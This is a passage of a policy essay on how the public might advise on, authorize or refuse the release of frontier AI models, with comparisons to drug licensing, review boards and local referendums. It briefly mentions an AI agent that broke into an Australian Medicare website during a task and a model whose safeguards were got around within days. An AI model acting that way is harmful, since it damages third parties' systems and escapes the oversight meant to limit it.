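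With 80% of the organizations installing the repair, total break-ins fall from 500 to 400, but the remaining 2,000 organizations are worse off. About 100 of them would have suffered a break-in without the model, and now 400 do. If fewer than 75% had installed the repair, the total would have risen. Large banks repair their software within days, so the organizations without the repair are probably more often places like a village clinic, which may have nobody responsible for doing so. The clinic is in the same position as the district that got all ten factories.

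Waiting longer would shrink this group without protecting those still in it. If 95% had installed the repair, there would be only 100 break-ins, but each of the last 500 organizations would still face a 20% risk instead of 5%. Someone could do the repairs for them, and the executive order tells federal agencies to make cybersecurity tools available to small hospitals, banks and utilities. Or the developer could make the public version so hard to misuse that even a clinic that hasn't installed the repair faces no more than its original 5% risk. The developer could try to demonstrate this before the release, and an outside tester could try to refute it. A test by the developer alone would not be enough, because the Fable 5 safeguards lasted only three days before the government acted on a way around them.

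The argument from urgency has grown weaker because the chosen defenders already have their tool. Many other defenders were never chosen, including the volunteers who maintain much of the world's public software. Their exclusion is a good reason to invite more of them, but it does little to justify a general release of something like Fable 5, because its safeguards were supposed to block the searches a volunteer would want to run.

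A justification for the first stage of a release does not justify the second, just as the case for the ambulance phase of the PolyHeme trial did not justify the hospital phase. A developer with good reasons to give defenders a model in April still needs separate reasons to sell it to everyone in June, and someone other than the developer should decide whether it has them.

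## Can consultations and citizens' panels legitimize a release?

AI companies have been consulting the public since at least 2022. They have surveyed their customers, paid people to rank a chatbot's answers, and brought hundreds of people together online to discuss AI agents and camera glasses. The companies always made the final decision themselves, so none of these exercises could authorize a release. The organizers asked how a model or product should behave, or what people hoped and feared from AI in general. They did not ask for advice about a release, though the exercises could have produced useful advice, as a town hall can about a medical trial.

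### Surveys and open comment

People who already use a product are the easiest to consult. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude, in 159 countries, within a week. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the questions covered how people use AI and what they hope to use it for. If the respondents were a random sample of Claude's users, the chance error on any percentage would be about a third of a percentage point, but the survey would still leave out everyone who does not use Claude.

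The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project runs the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys that are not limited to one company's customers. In the project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. A developer looking for public support could quote the first figure and a critic could quote the second, but neither shows whether people would accept a particular model with particular safeguards.

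The project lists Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that used the results, partly to decide what to evaluate. This gives the public real influence, because evaluators can look for a danger it has pointed out. But a round on AI agents came too late to affect whether companies released them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says deployment "is happening right now".

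Open comment lets non-users take part too. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and invites feedback on it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) also reports pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes. Anyone who knows the Model Spec exists can read it and object, but OpenAI does not have to reply.

### Public red-teaming

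Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Companies usually give this work to their own staff or to hired specialists, but some events have opened it to the public. In August 2023, leading developers let visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, attack their language models. The following February, organizers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, held an event that combined red-teaming with discussion of how Black residents might use the models.

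Red-teaming does not need a representative sample, because one person who gets a model to give dangerous medical advice has found a fault, whatever everyone else thinks of the model. Participants notice failures that engineers miss, such as an insult that only members of their own community would recognize. They also learn how the models go wrong.

The developers receive examples of faults that they can use to improve the model, but participants usually cannot tell whether their examples led to any retraining. Participants also have no way to object to the release itself, so someone who thinks a company should not sell a model at all can only help to improve it. A visitor who types questions into a chatbot is also unlikely to discover what an agent will do to a stranger's website over several hours, which is how the Medicare break-in happened.

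### Asking people what values a model should have

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for Claude, a list of principles the company uses in training. Participants proposed principles on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the researchers reduced the suggestions to 75 principles. These overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and tended to describe good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. A model trained on it did as well as the original on performance tests and was less biased.

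Anthropic therefore had evidence that public input need not make a model worse. Yet a small internal team wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026. Landemore notes that the team took input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that companies have explored democratic methods of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

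OpenAI has gone further in acting on what people told it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choice. Researchers then had one of OpenAI's models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

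That figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the rules had already learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. A ranking also cannot show that someone dislikes all four answers or has no preference. In *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), Montreal residents compared images of public spaces from two versions of a model. They favoured the retrained version in 700 cases and the original in 300, but were neutral in 1,100. The retrained version was therefore preferred in a third of all cases, but in 70% if the neutral answers are left out.

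OpenAI's staff looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and sent them through internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it clarified a rule on political content but did not allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups, although participants had supported both.

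OpenAI could reject these requests without making the exercise token. Participants had judged single conversations, while the company's reviewers also had to consider how someone might use a permissive rule to manipulate people on a mass scale. OpenAI gave reasons and changed some of its rules. But it did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, and it acknowledged that a largely automated process might not offer enough legitimacy.

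In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants had rated or written themselves for judging answers to 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the full list includes a request to explain the Islamic context, which the shorter one omits. Publishing both versions lets outsiders see what was left out. OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

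All of this work concerns what a model should say to its users. Participants could ask for an answer on basic income to cite evidence, but they could not ask OpenAI to keep a model off the internet or to delay its release. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects those decisions. By that standard, OpenAI gave the public some influence over what its models say but none over its other decisions.

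### Deliberative polls with companies

A mini-public is a group of people chosen by lot to mirror a population. The group learns about a question, deliberates and reports. One form is the Deliberative Poll, developed by James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

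Meta has worked with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Later forums covered chatbots and AI agents, and in November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI and camera. The share who opposed glasses that constantly process the wearer's surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 54.7% before the discussions to 72.7% after (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Support fell only from 18.2% to 16.0%, so most of the change came from people who had been in the middle or had no opinion. An ordinary survey would have polled these people before they had made up their minds.

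Participants worried about the people the glasses would film, who are affected without being users. But the organizers had written the proposals from the wearer's point of view. Participants could support or oppose letting wearers, companies, governments or the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses in public, or having no rules. Afterwards, 67.9% supported leaving the decision to wearers, guided by social norms, and 38.9% supported leaving it to governments. None of the proposals gave the person on camera a say. The organizers also did not ask whether Meta should sell the glasses, which it was already doing.

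Deliberation also made people more positive about AI. In November 2025, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%, and the share had risen in every country at the earlier forums on chatbots and agents. Participants may have learned that some of their fears were unfounded, or they may have warmed to a company's products after discussing them for several hours at the company's invitation. A control group that only answers the surveys can rule out the effect of outside news, but it cannot separate these two explanations.

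The same month, the lab held an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones unless the user had to approve the final step.

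The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that agents will be released and that the public are future customers. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results confirmed the importance of the company's existing priorities, and Meta hoped the forum would be a blueprint for further discussion. Neither company named a product it would change. The lab has announced another forum for 2026.

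The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab came closer to asking about permission in October 2025, when it convened 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with no company as host. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, they discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which could bind companies. But that law covers algorithms that help make decisions about people, not generative models, and the participants discussed rules for such systems in general.

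### Twenty people out of a thousand

A well-drawn panel can represent a country accurately and still reveal almost nothing about the people most at risk. Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 people at random and half of them approve of a release. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 3.1 percentage points.

Now suppose that the release mainly endangers a group that makes up 2% of the population, such as people with a certain disability. The panel will include about 20 of them. If half of these approve, the margin for the group is

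1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 21.9 percentage points.

True approval in the group these 20 panelists represent could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%, so the developer would not know whether most of the group objects. Even if all 20 switched from approval to opposition, overall approval would fall by only two points, which is within the panel's margin of error.

Discussion would help only a little. If the organizers divided the panel at random into groups of ten, about four in five groups would include nobody from the 2%, so most participants would never hear from the people who bear the risk.

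Enlarging the panel would be expensive, because it would take about 50,000 people to bring the small group's margin of error down to three points. A separate sample of 100 people from the group would cut it to about ten points. The organizers could also hold a panel for that group alone and report its answers separately. But they first have to decide which groups a release endangers, and a developer that overlooks the volunteers who maintain public software will not recruit them.

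### When professionals stand in for families

Organizers who cannot easily reach a group often invite people who work with that group instead. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did this before introducing the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool scores a family's risk when someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The county described its preparations, which included an outside ethical review, as a model of responsible practice.

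Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined the official record. The county told the public that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". A later evaluation identifies these stakeholders as the child-welfare department's own staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions participation by families whose data the tool would score.

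This changed what the county heard. At the meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. In separate research, affected families objected that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the county considered this objection, even to reject it. The ethical review examined whether the tool was accurate, and stated that it was hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available. But greater accuracy does not address a family's objection to being scored for poverty.

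Pandey and Saxena read documents but did not interview the people who attended, so some families may have spoken without anyone recording it. They also argue that institutions generally record the kinds of input they can process, such as attendance or requests for adjustments, and filter out demands not to deploy a system at all. They interpret a case that partly contradicts this theory as showing where the problem has moved, which makes the theory hard to disprove. But their finding about Allegheny does not depend on the theory. The county called professionals "the community", and its own documents do not show that it asked the families.

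In Oakland, California, by contrast, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered a recommendation from a citizens' privacy commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission cannot forbid a purchase. Its nine volunteers also had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit claimed that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents they had requested. A city can easily ignore advisers who lack access to information, even when the law requires it to consult them.

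An AI developer could make Allegheny's mistake by asking security companies about a model that finds software flaws and counting this as consultation with the clinics that run the software. The companies know more about the flaws, but the clinics will have to cancel appointments when their computers fail.

### Do people accept a decision they voted against?

Political scientists call it "losers' consent" when people who lose a vote still accept the decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make this more likely.

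The participants were 181 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About half first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their opinions on work. About half used an interactive display that showed other participants as figures, arranged by a model's prediction of how strongly they would support a proposal. They listened to recordings of people from across that range talking about their own experiences. Some participants did both the interview and the display, some did one, and some did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then saw a decision that went against their own vote.

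The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been through the interview. The average person who saw it was more trusting than about three quarters of those who did not. People who saw it also understood the decision better. The effect on willingness to comply was about half as large and less certain. People's opinions of the proposals did not change, though they apparently came to respect the other side.

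The interview made people feel more heard but did little for their trust. It also seemed to weaken the display's effect on trust, which fell from 0.71 standard deviations to 0.18 among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and were more upset by the loss. If so, a company that interviews tens of thousands of users and then does what it had already planned may leave them more resentful than if it had not asked.

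The decisions were simulated, and no participant's vote could affect them. To make each defeat believable, the researchers chose which genuine profiles to show, so that supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing their own recordings convinced them that the profiles were genuine.

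This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it shows that a good display can increase trust in a process that gives people no influence. A developer could use the same display to explain a real vote or to make people more willing to accept one that has no effect. The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone whose clinic faces a higher risk of attack may be harder to persuade with a stranger's life story.

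### Could a billion people deliberate?

Landemore argues that these exercises have been far too small. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers called for urgent action on AI by economists, policymakers and technology leaders. Landemore objects that their statement mentions society only as a beneficiary. In August, she proposed to involve the public through AI companies, because nobody else, including governments and international bodies, can reach so many people so quickly and directly. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June.

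Under the plan, AI models would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. This could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft together online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it. The result would not be legally binding, but Landemore expects it to gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

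Parts of this already exist. Ireland and France have held national citizens' assemblies on other subjects, and California runs an online deliberation about AI's effects on work and society. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels presents the California project as a working example of the second stage. The question of what AI should never do is also closer to a release decision than anything the companies have asked. If the public said no company should release a model able to break into hospitals' computer systems, a developer would at least have to explain why that did not apply to its own model.

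The obvious objection is that the companies would convene their own judges. They would also choose the wording, run the interviews and summarize the answers with models they had trained. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, agrees that a small number of people now decide for everyone else, but thinks the proposal falls far short of a solution. OpenAI's 80% figure has this problem on a small scale, because the company's own model helped determine how much the public agreed with the company's rules.

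Landemore anticipates much of this. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries and less diverse than moral views across the world. She suggests having several models debate so that people can inspect their disagreements, but concedes that a few laboratories would still control them all. For this reason, the later stages rely on human deliberation, and the United Nations would convene the last one.

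She also concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. The comparison gives her limited support, because women won the vote and could then hold governments to account, while people left out of a company's consultation gain no power over the company. The first stage would also reach people through chatbots and so miss anyone who does not use them. If that stage shaped the questions for the later ones, non-users would join a discussion that users had already framed.

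Handing the process to public bodies sooner would answer the main objection but raise others. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the reliance on temporary mini-publics and proposes that researchers study lasting democratic publics instead. One practical reason to share this doubt is that an assembly disbands after it reports, so if a company then ignores the report, nobody from the assembly has the job of objecting.

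### What would make them more than token?

The table applies the six tests to each method as a way to decide on a release. The last row describes a proposal, so its entries are predictions.

| Method | Reach | Accurate information | Timing | Power | Accountability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and open comment | Mostly users and people who volunteer | Little beyond the question | Often after release | None | No duty to reply | None |
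| Public red-teaming | People who attend | First-hand, but only about faults | After the company has built the model | None | Outsiders seldom see what changed | May lead to repairs |
| Value elicitation | Paid participants; no special place for non-users | Single conversations | Before a change of rules, not before a release | None | Some published reasons | The company can revise its rules |
| Deliberative polls | A cross-section of the public | Good, within the organizers' questions | Before some product choices | None | Public report, no duty to act | None |
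| Global deliberation | Users first, others later | Depends on the models and organizers | Before later releases | Moral pressure | Loss of reputation | None |

No method passes the test of power, but each could become genuine advice on a release if its organizers made a few changes.

A survey would need to include non-users, describe an actual release plan, and let respondents choose delay or restricted access. The developer should publish the results for each exposed group and respond to them before the release. Red-teamers could test the model before the developer sets a release date, and a serious finding could postpone the release until an outside tester confirms the fix. In value elicitation, participants could propose their own topics, including what the model should be unable to do for anyone, and check the developer's draft rules before they take effect.

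Deliberative polls need the least change because their procedure is already good. In the spring of 2026, about two months passed between Anthropic's offer of Mythos to selected defenders and the public release of Fable 5. An independent organizer with a panel already recruited could have used that time to ask its members whether the company should release the model now, wait until more organizations had repaired their software, or keep offering it only to defenders. A second panel, drawn from small clinics and volunteer maintainers, could have answered the same question separately. For the consultation to be more than token, Anthropic would have had to agree in advance that a release date could move, and to explain publicly any decision to release against the panels' advice.

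A global assembly could set conditions for a whole type of release, since it could not meet for every new model. Its organizers would need money and staff independent of the companies, and a smaller permanent body would have to check each release against the conditions. Even then, a company could ignore the assembly and accept the damage to its reputation.

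## Who could authorize or refuse a release on the public's behalf?

A company cannot legally ignore a refusal if the law requires it to get someone else's permission before a release. That permission could come from a regulator, an independent review board, people inside the company who represent those affected, or voters.

### A licence from a regulator

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, and the agency's staff examine the data themselves. For difficult cases, the FDA also convenes an advisory committee of outside specialists, usually in public. Patients can speak at the meeting, and the committee often includes a consumer representative. The committee's vote does not bind the agency. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted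 overwhelmingly that the evidence was not good enough. Only the agency can refuse approval, under a law that an elected Congress passed and can change.

A licence for frontier models could follow the same steps. The developer would submit the model, its test results and a release plan. The agency would run its own tests, hear from the public, and approve the plan, refuse it or attach conditions, such as restricting the model to vetted users for three months. Releasing a frontier model without a licence would be illegal.

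Congress has been discussing a weaker power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that three senators were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block advanced models it judged unsafe, and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. A drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, whereas under a power to block, a model goes on sale unless the agency objects in time. An agency with too few staff would therefore let models through by default. The senators had not published a text, and the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. One of the senators, Ted Cruz, said the work concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A regulator limited to those threats could not block a model over the risk of widespread invented citations in court filings.

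A House draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Developers would have the advantage of following one set of rules. But if the federal regulator failed to act during that time, California or Illinois could not step in.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices. Because they expect political resistance to mandatory certification, they propose voluntary certification, with a cap on liability to attract developers. A developer could still release a model without the certificate, so the federal body would have no power to refuse a release. Kierans and colleagues also warn that safety procedures can become a formality. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan's system encouraged people to overlook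 uncomfortable facts while complying on paper.

Members of the public can take part in a licensing process and still have their main objection excluded. *Public engagement pathways for emerging GM insect technologies* describes how EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, consults on genetically modified insects. EFSA accepts comments on the technical risk assessment but rules the underlying values and trade-offs out of scope. An AI regulator that worked this way would listen to someone who found an error in a benchmark, but not to someone who thought no company should sell such a model. A licensing law should therefore require the regulator to consider both how large the risk is and whether the people at risk have reason to accept it.

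### A review board for releases

The review boards that approve medical research could also serve as a model. A board of specialists and lay members would read the developer's plan, question the developer's staff, and approve, amend or refuse the release. Medical boards have this power only because the law requires researchers to obtain their approval. A board that a developer sets up voluntarily can give advice, but the developer can dissolve it after an unwelcome answer.

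Copying the medical system exactly would also copy its faults. A hospital's review board knows its own city, but an AI release isn't confined to one city. The institution that wants the research often pays for the board. A sponsor that is refused can try elsewhere, as Northfield did with PolyHeme after it was turned down in Milwaukee.

Being able to take a refused release to another board can greatly increase a developer's chance of approval. Suppose five boards each have a 30% chance of approving a doubtful release and decide independently. If the developer can try each board in turn until one approves, its chance of approval is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real boards would read much the same evidence, so their decisions would not be fully independent and the chance would be lower, though still above 30% unless they all decided alike.

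A legislature could prevent this by creating one national board, funding it through a levy that developers must pay regardless of the board's decisions, and making a refusal binding until the developer changes its plan or wins an appeal. Such a board would be much like a regulator, but it might still be worth having because lay members could judge individual releases while the regulator wrote the general standards.

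Lay members alone would not be enough. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* argues that putting local people on research committees gives them a voice, but that important choices, including whether to fund dangerous research at all, come long before a study reaches the committee. An AI board that first saw a model at release would likewise be too late to question the decision to train the model or the company's internal use of it.

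### Seats and vetoes inside the company

Affected people could also take part in the developer's own decisions. The trial of two sedatives gave six patients votes on its steering committee. If representatives of affected non-users held six of the 15 seats on the committee that approves a developer's releases, the other nine members could always outvote them under a simple majority rule. If a release needed two thirds, or ten votes, the six could block it by voting together. A tie-breaking rule can also decide who has power. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote in a tie.

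Finding people to fill the seats is harder. Survivors of lung failure have associations that can nominate someone, but the people an AI agent will harm next year do not yet know they will be harmed. Hospital associations or foundations that support public software could choose representatives, though this risks repeating Allegheny County's mistake of asking professionals instead of families. A veto works best for a group that already governs itself. The emergency exception let tribal governments keep their power to refuse research on their land, and researchers had no part in choosing those governments.

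Power that a company grants can also be fragile. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. After investors and most of the staff objected, Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. That dispute was over a chief executive, but a committee that blocked a valuable release could face similar pressure. A legislature would have to protect the committee members' seats. It should also limit each veto to a particular danger, because a dozen groups with unlimited vetoes would produce Hansson's society of stalemates. Software maintainers, for example, might be able to refuse agents with unrestricted internet access but not the model itself.

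### The Florida Keys vote on mosquitoes

Communities have sometimes voted on a technology that someone wanted to introduce locally. In the Florida Keys, the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* spread dengue fever in 2009 and 2010. The local mosquito control district turned to Oxitec, a British company that breeds male mosquitoes with a lethal gene. The males do not bite, and their offspring die before adulthood. The district publicized the idea, but *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes, Key West* reports that only half of the residents surveyed in June 2012 knew of it after 80 media and outreach activities, and half of those who did supported it.

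In August 2016 the FDA cleared a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. Because of local opposition, the district's elected board put the trial to a vote on 8 November. According to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016), the board asked Key Haven voters whether they favoured the district "conducting an effectiveness trial in Key Haven using genetically modified mosquitoes" to suppress a disease-carrying species. County voters received a similar question. The wording included the purpose of the trial but none of the objections to it.

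Key Haven voted against a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes by 65% to 35%, while the rest of the county voted in favor by 58% to 42% (Klingener, 2016, *Keys Voters Have Their Say On GMO Mosquitoes*). Neither vote was binding, but most of the five board members had said they would follow the result (Scientific American, *Florida Keys Voters Split on Genetically Modified Mosquito Trial*), and three of their seats were up for election the same day. The board ruled out Key Haven and approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys (KUNC, *Florida Keys Approves Trial Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes To Fight Zika*). The contract with Oxitec passed by three votes to two (Gov1, *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*).

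Key Haven could refuse only because officials counted its votes separately. It had 639 voters, and voters across the Keys cast about 40,000 votes, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. Adding Key Haven's votes to the rest would have lowered support from 58% to about 57.6%. The board would then have seen a clear majority for releasing mosquitoes in Key Haven, where almost two thirds of voters objected.

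Residents had less protection in August 2020, when the board approved a trial of a newer Oxitec mosquito by four votes to one before anyone had chosen a site. Keys Weekly reported that several residents asked for another referendum but no board member spoke in favour of one. The chair, Phil Goodman, called the decision "our job and our job alone". Goodman had a point, since voters had elected the board to control mosquitoes and 47 residents had caught dengue. In April 2021 Oxitec placed boxes of eggs on six volunteers' properties, from which about 12,000 males would fly out each week, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The volunteers' neighbours had voted only as part of the whole county, more than four years earlier and on an older version of the mosquito.

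*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* presents two opposing views of this history. In one view, it was a model of fair procedure, because citizens voted and petitioned, and Key Haven did not have to accept a risk it had refused. Critics reply that three federal agencies took turns claiming jurisdiction, that the company and environmental groups both swayed opinion, and that the district lectured residents instead of holding a dialogue. A petition against the trial gathered 165,000 signatures, so most signers must have lived far from Key Haven, where the mosquitoes would have been released. Both views have merit, but the separate vote worked as it should have, and the critics' complaints mostly concern the years before and after it.

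The releases were also fairly easy to end. After three seasons, Oxitec (2024) announced that monitoring had shown its mosquitoes disappearing from the environment on schedule. This is the company's own account, and Smithsonian Magazine noted that Oxitec had earlier declared the first trial a success before publishing any data.

### Forty-one votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers are large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* that voters favored limiting them in 40 of the 41 measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed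 review requirement for certain developments.

The 40 results differ greatly in legal force. Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters there rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for data centers. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding statements of opinion. Two others gave voters a continuing power to authorize future projects. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, a developer now needs voters' approval for any project that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or consume over half a million gallons of water daily.

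These votes do not show what Americans think of AI models. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the pace of AI building among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses anger over utility bills and pollution. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could vote against a data center because of the noise. The towns were also not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already arguing about a project.

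Even a binding refusal may not last. The newsletter Gradient Flow describes a small township that voted four to one against rezoning land for a data center. The developer sued, and the township settled because it could not afford to keep fighting a much richer opponent. The newsletter adds that a local ban may only move the computers to a place with weaker public review. The town would avoid the noise and the power lines, but the same models would still affect its residents.

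### Why nobody votes on a model

A developer cannot build a data center without suitable zoning and permits from the local government, so residents can vote to withhold approval. A company that releases a model needs no comparable approval from the town where its users live.

A building also has neighbours, so it is possible to decide who should vote on it. Voters could be identified for Oxitec's mosquitoes too, because they fly only a few hundred yards, and the company could respect Key Haven's refusal by releasing them on another island. An AI developer cannot move a model's effects away from a town that objects, because agents and their users can reach that town from anywhere.

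There is still a good case for asking people. In *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies*, experts interviewed in three countries thought that if a health measure carried personal risks, researchers should consult people through at least a community dialogue or survey, if not a referendum. They were especially concerned about studies nobody could opt out of, such as the release of modified mosquitoes. An AI release can also be impossible to opt out of. But a national ballot takes months to organize, while developers release new models every few weeks, and voters cannot see the confidential evidence about a particular model.

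Voters could more sensibly decide on a rule than on individual releases. In states where citizens can propose laws, they could vote on whether companies must get a regulator's approval before releasing a model that can break into hospitals' computers. The regulator would then apply the result to each model. The vote would have no effect if Congress barred states from passing such laws.

The table applies the six tests to all four mechanisms, assuming that a legislature has given each of them legal force.

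| Mechanism | Reach | Accurate information | Timing | Power | Accountability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Everyone in one country, through legislators and hearings | Regulator can demand confidential evidence | Before release, or before internal use if the law covers it | Strong within the regulator's remit | Courts and legislature | Can suspend a hosted model but not recall downloaded copies |
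| Review board | A few lay members | Board sees what the developer must submit | Before release | Strong if developers cannot choose another board | Written reasons and appeals | Can withdraw approval, with the same limit |
| Seats or vetoes | Groups organized enough to nominate someone | Good if members see internal reports | Earliest, even before training | Only with enough votes to block | To the groups that nominate members | Can demand withdrawal, with the same limit |
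| Direct vote | All voters, but a majority can outvote those at risk | Depends on the campaign | Too slow for single models | Strong if binding | Voters need not give reasons | A later vote can change the rule |

Licensing is the best option for power and accountability, while giving representatives seats inside the company is best for timing. A legislature could combine the two by letting those representatives alert the regulator before training begins, though neither mechanism would help a person in another country.

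### Releases that cross borders

OpenAI, a company based in the United States, ran the agent that reached the Australian Medicare site. An American regulator could have stopped the company from running it, but that regulator answers to American voters. A regulator that answers to Australians could only have kept the company's products off the Australian market, which would not have helped because the agent was not for sale and nobody in Australia was using it.

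Large markets have more influence over developers than small ones. If the European Union refused to admit a developer's products until it also restricted its agents abroad, the developer might comply to keep its European customers. A small Pacific state could make the same demand and lose access to the products while remaining exposed to the agents' effects.

The Espoo Convention of 1991 is a modest precedent from environmental law. A country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the affected country, consult it and let its public comment. The affected country cannot veto the project, but the country planning it must take the comments into account. An AI treaty could likewise require a licensing country to share its risk assessment with foreign safety agencies and answer their objections in writing before a release. Australians would then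 have a hearing before a government that can refuse the release, which they lack now, but their objections would not be binding.

Authorizing a release on the public's behalf would require an international body whose refusals bound every country with a frontier developer. Its voting rules would be contentious. With one vote per country, countries with a small share of the world's population could outvote the rest, while weighting votes by population would let a few large countries decide for everyone else. If every country had a veto, almost nothing would pass. The countries that host the developers would also have to accept refusals that lose them money and perhaps military advantage, which they have little reason to do at present. For the next few years, a duty to consult other countries is a more realistic aim. Approval should be hardest to get for models with downloadable weights (the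 numbers that make up a trained model), because no country can withdraw them once people elsewhere have copies.

### Capture, delay, secrecy and expertise

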